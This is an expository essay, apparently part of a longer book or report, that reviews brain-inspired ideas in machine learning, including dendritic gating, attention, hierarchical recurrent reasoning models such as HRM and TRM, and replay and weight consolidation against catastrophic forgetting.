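Neuromodulators, such as dopamine, noradrenaline and acetylcholine, provide broader context by spreading to many cells at once and changing how they respond or learn. According to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026), noradrenaline signals arousal and novelty and shifts an animal from familiar strategies towards exploring new ones, while dopamine and acetylcholine help control when synapses change. A crab's stomach, for example, is controlled by a cluster of about 30 neurons, and different neuromodulators make the same cells, with the same wiring, produce different rhythms, so a complete wiring diagram is not enough to predict what a circuit will do.

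### How deep a network does one neuron need?

If dendrites can gate their own inputs, a single neuron may be able to compute what a small network can. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) tested this in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* by training networks to imitate a detailed simulation of a rat pyramidal cell. The networks received the same input spikes as the simulated cell and had to predict its output to the millisecond. A convolutional network with seven layers of 128 channels did this very accurately. One hidden unit was enough to imitate a much simpler neuron model, which adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold.

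The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers. It attributes most of the complexity to NMDA receptors, channels that pass more current when nearby inputs have already raised the voltage, so the effect of one input depends on its neighbours. Without these receptors, a network with one hidden layer could imitate the cell.

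The depth needed to imitate a neuron depends heavily on the kind of network used. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, gave their model internal memories that fade at different speeds, as many quantities in a real cell do. With about 53,000 adjustable numbers, it matched the accuracy of the convolutional network, which had about 10 million. A version with dendrite-like branches needed only about 8,000. So it would be misleading to say that a neuron "is" a seven-layer network.

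Human neurons may be harder to imitate than rat neurons. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that networks of the same size were less accurate on models of human cells than on models of rat cells. *Dendrites and Efficiency* also describes experiments on dendrites that respond most strongly to an input just at their threshold and more weakly to a larger one. Such a dendrite can respond to either of two inputs but not to both together. No single threshold unit can do this, for much the same reason that it can't use the monkeys' cue.

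A neuron's behavior can be hard to predict, like the path of a falling leaf, without that complexity being useful for thinking. Some of the complexity may be a side effect of the cell's chemistry. To find out whether dendrites help machines, engineers have to build machines with and without artificial dendrites and compare the results.

### Gating in artificial networks

Most engineers who have tried gating wanted to prevent catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a network trains on new ones. In *Alleviating Catastrophic Forgetting Using Context-Dependent Gating and Synaptic Stabilization*, Masse, Grant and Freedman (2018) used a network with two hidden layers of 2,000 units each. For each task, they chose 80% of the hidden units at random and set their activity to zero during both training and testing. They combined this with stabilisation, which makes the weights important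 to earlier tasks harder to change.

The network had to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels were scrambled in a new way for each task. The table gives the average accuracy across all tasks learned so far.

| Method | After 10 tasks | After 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 52.5% | 19.1% |
| Gating alone | 97.1% | 61.4% |
| Stabilisation alone | 97.0% | 82.3% |
| Stabilisation, with the cue as an added input | – | 89.6% |
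| Stabilisation and added cue, with five separate subnetworks | – | 93.1% |
| Stabilisation and gating | – | 95.4% |

These results include a fairly good ablation of gating. Adding a cue that identified the task raised accuracy by about seven percentage points, while using the same information for gating raised it by 13. After 500 tasks, gating combined with stabilisation scored 90.7%, compared with 54.9% for stabilisation alone.

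*Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) calls it surprising that gating did so poorly by itself, but simple arithmetic explains much of this. With 20% of units active, a task uses about 4% of the connections between the two hidden layers. The next nine tasks leave about 69% of the first task's connections untouched (0.96^9), but the next 99 leave fewer than 2% untouched (0.96^99). Gating reduces the overlap between tasks, but as tasks accumulate, something else has to protect the weights they share.

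Iyer, Grewal and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding Catastrophe*, made the gates learnable by giving each unit several artificial dendrites. The ordinary input x and the context c arrive separately, and the unit's output is

(w·x + b) × σ(max_j u_j·c)

where u_j holds the weights of dendrite j, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the ordinary input adds up to 2 and the strongest dendrite responds with +3, the output is 2 × 0.95 = 1.9. If the dendrite responds with −3, the output is only about 0.1. Each layer then keeps its most active units and sets the rest to zero. In practice, the network worked best when it used the dendrite with the largest response in either direction.

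The same design did well at learning scrambled-digit tasks one after another and at learning several robot-arm tasks together. It formed partly separate groups of active units for different tasks, without anyone assigning them in advance.

Artificial networks can borrow from dendrites without using context. *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning* (Chavlis and Poirazi, 2024) copies the way each dendrite samples only part of a cell's input. For example, a unit with eight dendrites that each receive 16 pixels needs 136 weights, whereas a unit connected to every pixel of a 28×28 image needs 784. The paper's networks beat ordinary ones on several image tasks with far fewer weights. This is a useful result about sparse wiring, but it isn't evidence for top-down context.

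Ahsan Adeel has developed a closer imitation of Larkum's cells, the "two-point neuron", which has one site for driving input and another for context. In a network that processes noisy speech, the speaker's lip movements act as context, amplifying sounds that match them and suppressing others. In 2023 Adeel and colleagues estimated that the design could save 62% of the energy in one training set-up and up to 99.9% per pass through the network in another. The estimates are promising, but they compare the design with the team's own baseline, and such gains often shrink against a well-tuned competitor.

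One limit of much of this work is that somebody often has to identify the task. Masse's network needs the task label even during testing, when a real robot might not have one. Iyer and colleagues partly avoided this on the digit tasks by storing the average image for each task and choosing the closest match, but scrambled images are unusually easy to tell apart this way. *Neuromodulation-inspired gated associative memory networks* (2025) goes further by letting a network's own activity set its gates, though only in a model of memory retrieval. Tafazoli's monkeys, by contrast, worked out the task from rewards alone.

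The other limit is scale. Scrambled digits are a very artificial test, and methods that work on handwritten digits often fail on harder images, as local learning rules did. Zador and colleagues still list neuromodulatory gating and dendritic computation as goals for the next five years.

### Attention is also gating

The transformer does context-dependent computation at a far larger scale. In each attention operation, a token's list of numbers produces three shorter lists through learned weights. The query represents what the token is looking for, the key what it can be found by, and the value the information it passes on. For token i, the output is

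output_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j, where a_ij = exp(q_i·k_j / √d) / Σ_n exp(q_i·k_n / √d)

Here q, k and v are the query, key and value, d is the length of each key, and both sums run over the tokens up to and including i. The exponentials make every weight positive, and the division makes the weights add up to 1.

The table shows the calculation for "bank" in the three tokens "the river bank", with d = 4. In this example, the two numbers in each value stand for water and money, though numbers in real models rarely have such clear meanings.

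| Token j | q·k | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Weight | Value (water, money) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 | (0, 0) |
| river | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 | (1, 0) |
| bank | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 | (0.5, 0.5) |

The output is 0.90 for water and 0.06 for money. If "river" is replaced by "savings", which has the same score and a value of (0, 1), the two results swap.

Attention multiplies each value by a weight that the model computes from the context, so it meets the definition of gating used for brains. It can also solve the monkeys' task. If the motion cue's query matches the key for motion, the output will be almost entirely the value for motion.

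Dehghani and Levin describe biological systems in which context comes from higher levels. In a language model, the context for a word like "bank" comes from another token in the same layer, so a machine can have rich context dependence without a hierarchy of control.

### Learning from the prompt and routing to experts

A trained transformer can also pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, an ability called in-context learning. Given "sea → mer, dog → chien, bread →", a good language model continues with "pain", and given "sea → Meer, dog → Hund, bread →", it continues with "Brot". The weights and the last word are the same in both cases, but the examples change the computation. OpenAI's GPT-3 made this ability famous in 2020.

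Attention can do a simple form of learning by itself. Suppose that the prompt contains examples x_i with answers y_i, and the task is to predict the answer for a new x. A linear model that starts with zero weights and takes one training step of size η to reduce its squared error ends up with the weights ηΣ y_i x_i. Its prediction for x is

η Σ_i y_i (x_i·x)

This is attention without the exponentials, with x as the query, the x_i as keys and the y_i as values. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues published this construction in 2022 and found that small transformers trained on such problems learned something close to it. Whether large language models work this way on ordinary text is much less certain.

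In-context learning removes much of the need for a task label, since a user can describe the task in words or let the model infer it from examples. But what the model learns this way lasts only as long as the text remains available to it.

Expert routing is closer to Masse's gating. Many layers of a mixture-of-experts model contain several small networks, called experts, instead of one. For each token, a router scores the experts, runs the few with the highest scores and multiplies their outputs by weights based on those scores. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed an early version in 1991, partly to stop different subtasks from interfering with each other.

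DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model released in December 2024, has 256 such experts in most of its layers and uses eight of them for each token, plus one that is always on. Only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights are active at a time. It has about 120,000 times as many weights as Masse's network, and it learns its own routing without task labels. But developers today use routing mainly to save computation, and routing alone doesn't prevent forgetting when they train a model on something new.

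Brain-inspired gating therefore has to compete with forms of gating that already work at scale. A fair test would add artificial dendrites to a transformer and compare it, at matched compute, with a transformer that has more attention or more experts instead. The digit experiments mostly compared gated networks with ordinary networks that had no gating.

### Did attention come from the brain?

Zador and colleagues write that attention in transformers draws on a principle of the cortex, that a brain must direct its limited resources to relevant inputs. They count it among the insights that engineers took from specific findings in neuroscience, but the history only weakly supports this. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced the direct ancestor of transformer attention in 2014 to improve machine translation. Earlier systems had compressed a whole sentence into one fixed-length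 list of numbers, which worked badly for long sentences. Bahdanau later recalled thinking of how a person's gaze moves back and forth between the two texts when translating. The inspiration was therefore a general principle of human behaviour, and the formula was not derived from any known brain circuit.

Researchers have since found close mathematical links between attention and models of memory. In a Hopfield network, which John Hopfield described in 1982, a partial or noisy pattern settles into the stored pattern it most resembles. The original design could reliably store only about 0.14 patterns per neuron. In 2020, Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues studied a newer version with far greater capacity, which updates its state ξ by

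new ξ = Σ_j a_j x_j, where a_j is proportional to exp(β x_j·ξ)

and the x_j are the stored patterns. With β = 1/√d, one update is the same as attention in which the stored patterns serve as both keys and values. A transformer usually has different keys and values and makes only one update per layer, whereas a Hopfield network can repeat the update until it settles. Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield showed that ordinary two-way connections and an extra layer of neurons could implement such a memory, which makes it more plausible as biology.

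In 2023, Leo Kozachkov, Ksenia Kastanenka and Krotov proposed a more detailed circuit that uses astrocytes. These cells wrap around synapses, and a single astrocyte can contact 100,000 synapses or more. In the model, synapses between neurons store the links between keys and values. The astrocyte adds up activity across many synapses and does the division in the attention formula, which is hard for a single synapse because the division needs a total over all tokens. Zador and colleagues mention that short-lived changes in synapses could also act like a transformer's context window.

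All of these proposals show that biology could implement attention, or something close to it, but not that it does. They also can't show that engineers copied attention from biology, since the transformer predates them. The equivalence is not very surprising, because networks of neurons can approximate almost any calculation. If brains do use something like attention, evolution and engineers most likely found similar solutions to a common problem. That would be good evidence that the principle is useful, but it would give engineers little reason to add astrocytes to a machine that already performs the division in ordinary arithmetic.

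The astrocyte proposal at least makes a testable prediction. If astrocytes supply the division, blocking their calcium signals should make a circuit's response grow with the number of matching memories instead of staying on a steady scale.

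## Fast and slow modules: testing hierarchy in time

Attention gives a transformer plenty of context, but its layers all run at the same speed, whereas the brain has faster and slower parts. In 2014 John Murray and colleagues compared recordings from seven areas of the macaque cortex. The neurons' spontaneous fluctuations faded in less than a tenth of a second in some sensory areas but lasted roughly three times as long in part of the frontal cortex. A machine could copy this with a slow module that guides a fast one. Researchers have tested this idea more carefully than most brain-inspired hierarchies, largely because of a small network that became famous in 2025.

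Engineers had built similar hierarchies before. The Clockwork RNN, which Jan Koutník and colleagues published in 2014, divides a recurrent network's units into groups that update at different intervals, such as every step, every second step or every fourth. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from reward, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced "options" in 1999. An option is a routine such as "go to the kitchen", with a rule for when it can start, a policy for choosing actions and a rule for when it ends. A higher level picks the options, so it makes fewer decisions than the level below. Programs with this kind of hierarchy often learned faster than programs without it. But in 2019 Ofir Nachum and colleagues found that most of the benefit in their simulated robot tasks came from better exploration, and that simpler programs without a hierarchy did about as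 well when they explored in a similar way.

### How the Hierarchical Reasoning Model works

A transformer performs the same number of steps on every pass, however hard the problem. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, found that widening a transformer didn't help it solve hard Sudoku puzzles, but adding layers did. Their Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), developed at the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence, gets its depth from recurrence, running the same few layers many times.

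HRM has a fast module and a slow module, each a four-layer transformer with its own state. For a Sudoku, a state is a list of 512 numbers for each of the 81 cells. Let x be the encoded puzzle, z_L the fast state and z_H the slow state. At step i,

z_L(i) = f_L(z_L(i−1), z_H(i−1), x)

z_H(i) = f_H(z_H(i−1), z_L(i)) if i is a multiple of T, and otherwise z_H(i) = z_H(i−1)

The slow module therefore runs once for every T fast steps. After N such cycles, an output layer turns the slow state into an answer. In the main experiments, N and T were both 2, so one pass calls the modules six times.

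A toy version with one number per state illustrates a pass. Suppose the fast module computes (z_L + z_H + x)/2, the slow module computes z_L/2, the input x is 4, and both states, z_L and z_H, start at 0.

| Call | Module | New state | Where the fast state would settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fast | (0 + 0 + 4)/2 = 2 | 4 |
| 2 | Fast | (2 + 0 + 4)/2 = 3 | 4 |
| 3 | Slow | 3/2 = 1.5 | 5.5 |
| 4 | Fast | (3 + 1.5 + 4)/2 = 4.25 | 5.5 |
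| 5 | Fast | (4.25 + 1.5 + 4)/2 ≈ 4.88 | 5.5 |
| 6 | Slow | 4.88/2 ≈ 2.44 | 6.44 |

While the slow state stays fixed, the fast state moves towards a resting value in ever smaller steps. The slow update then shifts the resting value, and the fast state starts moving towards the new one. Wang and colleagues call this "hierarchical convergence". They argue that an ordinary recurrent network tends to settle too early, after which further steps achieve nothing.

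HRM runs this whole process up to 16 times, and each pass is called a segment. Each new segment starts from the states the previous one reached, with the same puzzle as input. In the toy version, the slow state would gradually approach 4. During training, the software compares the answer with the correct one after every segment and adjusts the weights each time, a method known as deep supervision. With six calls of four layers in each of 16 segments, the computation is 384 layers deep, although the network stores only eight layers.

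HRM also learns when to stop. After each segment, it uses the slow state to compute two values between 0 and 1, one for halting and one for continuing. It halts when it reaches the maximum number of segments, or when the halting value exceeds the continuing value and a minimum number of segments is complete. The minimum is usually one, but the software sometimes picks a larger one at random so that the network is also trained on longer runs. Training pulls the halting value towards 1 if the current answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It pulls the continuing value towards the higher of the next segment's two values or, at the segment limit, towards the next halting value. Halting early mostly saves time during training. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, point out that the released code normally runs every segment at test time, and they found that stopping earlier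 didn't improve accuracy.

Backpropagating through every call would take a lot of memory, so HRM backpropagates through only the last fast call and the last slow call. Wang and colleagues justify this shortcut with a theorem about networks whose states have stopped changing, and also argue that it is more biologically plausible. In the toy version, a small rise in the input eventually raises the slow state by the same amount. The shortcut computes only a quarter of that, because each of the last two calls halves the effect. When each state has thousands of numbers, the shortcut can also get the direction of the change wrong.

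### The original results and the comparison with mice

HRM has 27 million weights and learns each type of puzzle from scratch, without first training on text. One of its tests was ARC-AGI-1, which François Chollet published in 2019. Each task shows two or three pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver gets two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has harder tasks of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3 consists of the unfamiliar games on which ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra.

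HRM scored 40.3% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, ahead of 34.5% for OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high. It also found the shortest path in about three quarters of a set of large mazes, while the language models in the comparison solved none. HRM solved 55% of hard Sudoku puzzles after training on 1,000 examples. The near-perfect version trained on 3.8 million, although the abstract gives the impression that 1,000 were enough for "nearly perfect" performance.

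Wang and colleagues also compared HRM with the mouse cortex, using the participation ratio

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance of the activity along one direction. If ten directions share the variance equally, the ratio is 10, and if one direction has all of it, the ratio is 1. After training on Sudoku, the slow state had a ratio of 90 and the fast state 30. Before training, both were close to 41. In mice, higher cortical areas also have higher ratios than lower ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational. The slow state also has to hold the whole answer, since the output layer reads nothing else, and this could easily explain the difference without any deeper resemblance to the cortex.

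### What ARC Prize found

ARC Prize roughly reproduced HRM's public score, at 41%, and then tested the model on tasks it couldn't have seen. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports 32% on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2% on 120 ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The 32% score is impressive for such a small network. A model that had only overfitted the public tasks would probably have dropped to about 10%. ARC Prize didn't regard the 2% score as meaningful progress.

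They then replaced both modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the training procedure the same. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM. With only one segment, the two performed equally well. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of the gap.

The outer loop made a much bigger difference. Allowing a single refinement raised the score by 13 points, and allowing eight segments instead of one doubled the score. Much of this benefit came from training with more segments. A network trained with up to 16 segments but limited to one at test time still scored over 15 points higher than a network trained and tested with one.

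HRM's training set included the example pairs from the evaluation tasks, though not the answers to the test grids. When ARC Prize trained it on those 400 tasks alone, without the other 560 in the original set-up, it still scored 31%. At test time, HRM receives the new grid and a label for the task, but not the examples. It must learn what each label means during training, so it can't attempt a task that wasn't in its training set. This makes HRM a poor model of how a person approaches an unfamiliar puzzle, however well its modules imitate the cortex.

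### Is the slow module planning?

Ge and colleagues removed the slow module and gave the fast one eight layers, keeping the total number of layers the same. On Sudoku, this version was as accurate as HRM or slightly more so, and trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) compared HRM with networks of broadly similar size. A recurrent transformer with a single state solved slightly more Sudoku puzzles than HRM, while a single-pass transformer did far worse. Recurrence was clearly important for these puzzles, but a separate slow level was not.

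Rodrigues and Kang also interfered with the states of trained HRMs. In the Sudoku network, the slow state held the developing solution. Freezing it after the first segment reduced accuracy per cell by nine percentage points, while freezing the fast state had almost no effect. In the maze network, by contrast, swapping in the fast state from another maze at any segment from the fourth onwards reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points. Swapping in another maze's slow state had little effect until the final segment. Training therefore produces a division of labour that depends on the task, and the slow module doesn't reliably become a planner with the fast one in a supporting role.

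HRM may not be planning in any strong sense. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that it sometimes failed Sudoku puzzles with only one empty cell. On hard puzzles, its average error fell smoothly across segments, but the error on any single puzzle typically stayed flat for many segments and then dropped suddenly to zero. They compare this to repeated guessing. Adding easier puzzles to the training set removed the failures on simple puzzles and raised accuracy on hard ones from 54.5% to 59.9%. Also making many attempts per puzzle, using transformed copies of it and several saved versions of the network, raised accuracy on hard puzzles to 96.9%. If extra segments work partly as extra attempts, that would help explain why the outer loop matters so much more than the arrangement of modules inside it.

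### The Tiny Recursive Model and its single-state successor

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, dropped the biological argument and rebuilt the model around a simpler idea. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) keeps a current answer, y, and some working notes, z. A single two-layer network f updates both:

z ← f(x + y + z), six times

y ← f(y + z), once

TRM repeats this cycle three times per segment and backpropagates through all of the last cycle. The same network can do both jobs because only one kind of call includes the puzzle x. The table gives accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme, the hard Sudoku set, after training on 1,000 puzzles.

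| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% |
| TRM | 87.4% |
| TRM with separate networks for y and z | 82.4% |
| TRM with seven states | 77.6% |
| TRM with one state | 71.9% |
| TRM with HRM's gradient shortcut | 56.5% |

Nearly all of TRM's lead comes from removing the shortcut, which had seemed one of HRM's more brain-like features. Using one network for both jobs also improved accuracy and halved the number of weights.

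However, TRM did much worse with a single state, which is the best evidence from these puzzles for using two. Jolicoeur-Martineau explains that a network needs to store both its latest answer and the reasoning that led to it, and that a single state forces it to mix them. On this view, the states differ in what they store, not in how abstract they are. But TRM still updates the reasoning six times as often as the answer, so it keeps HRM's hierarchy of timescale without its separate networks.

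Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, found a way to keep the timescales and drop the second state. Their model, STRM, makes the same update at every call:

s ← (1 − a) ∘ s + a ∘ f(norm(s) + x)

Here norm puts the state on a standard scale, ∘ is again element-by-element multiplication, and a holds a fixed rate for each of the state's 512 channels, ranging from 1 to 1/49. A channel with a rate of 1 keeps only the latest result. After 30 more calls, a channel with a rate of 1/7 keeps about 1% of a result's original contribution, and one with a rate of 1/49 keeps 54%. The output layer reads only the slower half of the channels, so a result has to last a while before it can affect the answer.

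With the same number of weights and the same computation per segment, STRM's best versions averaged 92.1% on Sudoku-Extreme, compared with 88.3% for TRM. STRM also did better on a mixture of six kinds of pencil puzzle, including Sudoku, and about as well as TRM on mazes. Its ablation gives the clearest evidence for a range of timescales. With no averaging, the network solved over 99% of its training puzzles but only 55.0% of the test puzzles. Giving every channel the same rate of 1/7 raised the test score to 81.9%, and spreading the rates out raised it to 91.2%.

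That last gain of nine points may not come entirely from the timescales. With only one rate, the output layer has no slower channels to read, and letting it read every channel in the full model lowered the score by about four points. The ablation also used only two training runs per version. Still, the result suggests that slow memory helps mainly by preventing overfitting, and that it doesn't need a separate module to do this. A graded range of rates is arguably closer to what Murray's team found in the cortex than HRM's two speeds are.

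Glass and colleagues cite *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026), in which a transformer with one repeated block failed on Sudoku-Extreme unless it had extra tokens to use as memory. Together with TRM's ablation, this suggests that a looped network needs somewhere to keep information from earlier steps, which could be slow channels, a second state or memory tokens.

Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, compared separate fast and slow modules with shared ones at matched numbers of weights. Separate modules were slightly better on Sudoku and on predicting Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Shared modules were better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, and the two were nearly identical on an arithmetic puzzle that required finding the missing operators in a sum. Training details mattered far more than whether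 the modules were separate. On the arithmetic puzzle, changing which calls received derivatives, but not how many, raised accuracy on unfamiliar sums from 18% to 71%. Because training details can have such large effects, comparing two complete models reveals very little about hierarchy unless they share a training recipe.

### Two speeds in language models

Language is a more interesting test of the two-speed design than puzzles with a few hundred squares, which are a narrow test. In 2026, Sapient applied the design to text in HRM-Text, a model with about a billion weights that runs three fast steps and one slow step in each of two cycles. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained it for about $1,500 and, in *HRM-Text*, reported scores close to those of open models that had used roughly 100 to 400 times as much computation.

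Wang and colleagues also changed the training method. HRM-Text learned only from pairs of instructions and responses, rather than by predicting every token of ordinary text, and training counted only errors in the responses. They also changed the attention mask, which controls which tokens can draw on which others, so that tokens in the instruction could draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones. They added these changes one at a time, using the same amount of training compute for each version. The last column of the table averages all eight tests, including the three shown: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (competition mathematics).

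| Version | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, ordinary objective and mask | 40.6% | 48.4% | 35.4% | 41.9% |
| Transformer, response-only objective | 47.7% | 69.8% | 47.0% | 57.6% |
| Transformer, response-only objective and new mask | 53.2% | 75.1% | 48.4% | 65.3% |
| HRM, response-only objective and new mask | 60.7% | 84.5% | 56.2% | 73.4% |

The objective and the mask together raised the average by 23 points, and the HRM architecture added another eight. About three quarters of the improvement therefore came from changes unrelated to the brain-inspired design. The order of the changes makes little difference, since switching to HRM first would have added just under ten points. Eight points at equal training compute is still a substantial gain, although HRM-Text needs about four times as much computation per token at inference as a single-pass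 model of the same size.

HRM adds both recurrence and hierarchy to a transformer, and comparisons with other looped models help to separate their effects. On DROP, a test of reading comprehension, HRM scored 82.2%, a plain looped transformer 76.2%, and RINS, which also reuses part of the network, 79.9%. On MMLU, HRM again scored highest, followed by a transformer with three times as many weights at 56.7%, and the looped models scored lower still. This is fairly good evidence for HRM's form of recurrence, but it comes from the team that designed HRM. *Mimir* (2026) describes a model from another group that builds on the design and has about 1.8 billion weights.

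An independent test with stricter controls was less favourable. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 730 million weights on 336 billion tokens. One version had a single state, and the other had a fast and a slow state on HRM-Text's schedule. Both ran the same repeated block eight times, with the same input and training budget. The two-state version averaged about half a point lower across ten tests. It scored more than one point higher on three tests and more than one point lower on three others. The largest difference was on a set of competition mathematics problems, where the two-state version scored 22.0% and the single-state version scored 29.2%.

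Huang and colleagues used a single block for both states, as TRM does, whereas HRM-Text has separate modules. They are still testing the separate version, which could well do better because sharing takes more compute at this scale. Wang and colleagues trained a shared-module model with 0.6 billion weights on the same schedule as an HRM of equal size. It scored about the same on mathematics but needed twice the training compute, because every call ran the whole network instead of half of it. That would make separate modules a useful way to save computation, a more modest benefit than having a slow planner guide a fast worker.

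The strongest result in favour of two speeds comes from *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers* (Han, 2026). It compares two recurrent language models, each with about 1.2 billion weights and trained for 10,000 steps on web text. The model with fast and slow modules reached a perplexity of about 65, while the model that repeated a single block reached about 1,950. Han concludes that the hierarchy makes shared weights work.

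A gap this large more likely means that the flat model failed to train properly. A flat model with fewer than half as many weights did much better, with a perplexity of about 600, whereas a sound design normally improves with size. Huang and colleagues also trained single-state looped models without trouble. The two-speed model had other advantages too, including gates that limited how much its state could change at each step. The result least consistent with a benefit from the hierarchy is that the two-speed model did better when its slow module ran as often as the fast one, after every fast step, than when it ran after every third. More of the slow module's calls received derivatives in that setting, which may explain some of the improvement.

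### Recurrence, memory and general models

Recurrence has the strongest support of HRM's ingredients. Repeating a few layers greatly helps small networks on puzzles that take many steps, and this seems to work with or without two levels. A range of timescales is a plausible addition, with good evidence from Sudoku but none yet from large language models. The value of having two separate levels is doubtful. They helped in HRM-Text's own tests but made little or no consistent difference in most independent ones.

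Even recurrence helps less with language than with puzzles. Huang and colleagues compared a looped mixture-of-experts model with a 112-layer model that used the same amount of computation but had different weights in every layer. The unlooped model did better on seven of ten tests and the looped one on two, both of which required reasoning over information in the question. But the looped model stored only a quarter as many weights. Looping therefore mainly saves memory, which is useful when memory chips are scarce, but it doesn't make a model more intelligent for the same computation.

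General models have also overtaken the small recursive ones on ARC-AGI, the test that made HRM famous. The best model from Shakhvalieva and colleagues solved 59.5% of ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 11.7% of ARC-AGI-2 tasks. By autumn 2025, a system built around xAI's Grok 4 had already reached 79.6% and 29.4%, according to Jolicoeur-Martineau's list of scores. A year later, GPT-6 Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 was almost perfect. The small models still perform remarkably well for their size. HRM is tens of thousands of times smaller than Grok 4, and ARC Prize trained and ran it for about $1.50 per task.

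The general models did this partly by reasoning in text, which Wang and colleagues had dismissed as "a crutch, not a satisfactory solution". But writing out intermediate steps is also a form of recurrence. It lets a network of fixed depth take as many steps as a problem needs, and the text serves as a memory of the earlier ones.

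## Memory systems and learning after training

A model can use text as memory only while the text is available. To keep a skill permanently, a network has to change its weights, which risks the catastrophic forgetting that Masse's team tried to reduce with gating.

### Why networks forget

Suppose a single unit learns to predict café bills. Its two inputs are the numbers of coffees and cakes in an order, and its two weights, which start at zero, are its estimates of the prices. It first trains on orders of one coffee, which cost $2, and ends with weights (2, 0). It then trains only on orders of one coffee and one cake, which cost $6. Because the two inputs are equal, training raises both weights by the same amount until the total is right, at (4, 2). The unit now predicts $4 for a coffee instead of $2.

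The unit forgets because nothing in the second stage of training penalises a wrong price for coffee. It has the capacity to fit both orders, with weights (2, 4), and it learns those weights if the training mixes the two kinds of order.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989, after teaching a network to add one to other numbers and then to add two. The network quickly lost the first set of sums as it learned the second, which doesn't usually happen when children learn to add.

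### A fast hippocampus and a slow cortex

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed complementary learning systems theory to explain how brains avoid this. The hippocampus stores individual episodes after one or a few exposures. The neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, changes slowly and picks up what many episodes have in common. During sleep and rest, the hippocampus replays recent episodes, so the neocortex can learn them gradually, interleaved with older knowledge. This interleaving has the same effect as mixing the café orders.

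The hippocampus can learn quickly because it stores different memories in mostly different cells. If each memory activates a random 2% of hippocampal cells, two memories share on average 2% of their active cells, compared with 50% if each activated half of the cells. The random gates in Masse's networks reduced overlap in the same way.

Some of the evidence comes from Henry Molaison, who lost most of his hippocampus in an operation for epilepsy in 1953. He could no longer form lasting memories of events, but he kept many older ones and could still learn new movements. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and McNaughton found that hippocampal cells that had fired together while rats explored tended to fire together again during sleep. In 2009 Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues interrupted the bursts of activity in which this replay occurs, and the rats learned a maze more slowly. This is good causal evidence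 that the bursts help memory, although it doesn't show that they work by training the cortex.

The cortex can evidently learn fast, however, when new information fits what an animal already knows. In 2007 Dorothy Tse and colleagues taught rats where to find several flavours of food in an arena. The rats could then learn the locations of new flavours in a single trial, and these memories survived damage to the hippocampus two days later.

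### Replay and protected weights in artificial networks

DeepMind's Atari agent, which the company published in its full form in 2015, learned 49 video games from the screen and the score. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, so a network that trained on them in order would keep adjusting to whatever had just happened. The agent instead stored its last million experiences and trained on random batches of 32. An experience consists of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. Training reduces

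[r + γ max_a′ Q⁻(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]²

where Q(s, a) is the network's estimate of the future reward from taking action a, γ makes later rewards count slightly less, and Q⁻ is an older copy of the network. In the game Breakout, removing replay cut the score from 317 to 10, while removing the older copy cut it only to 241.

DeepMind cited hippocampal replay as a parallel, but Long-Ji Lin had introduced experience replay to machine learning in 1992, before Wilson and McNaughton's recordings. The agent used a separate network for each game, so replay only protected it from forgetting within a single game.

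James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind took on forgetting between tasks in 2017 with elastic weight consolidation, a form of the weight stabilisation that Masse's team later combined with gating. They took the idea from synapses that become more stable after learning. When the network moves from task A to task B, training reduces

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

where L_B is the error on task B, θ*_i is the value of weight i after task A, and λ sets the strength of the protection. The importance F_i is the average squared slope of the log-probability of the network's answers with respect to weight i. In the café example, the coffee weight has an importance of 1 and the cake weight 0, because the first orders contained no cake. Training then changes the cake weight and leaves the coffee weight alone, which gives exactly (2, 4).

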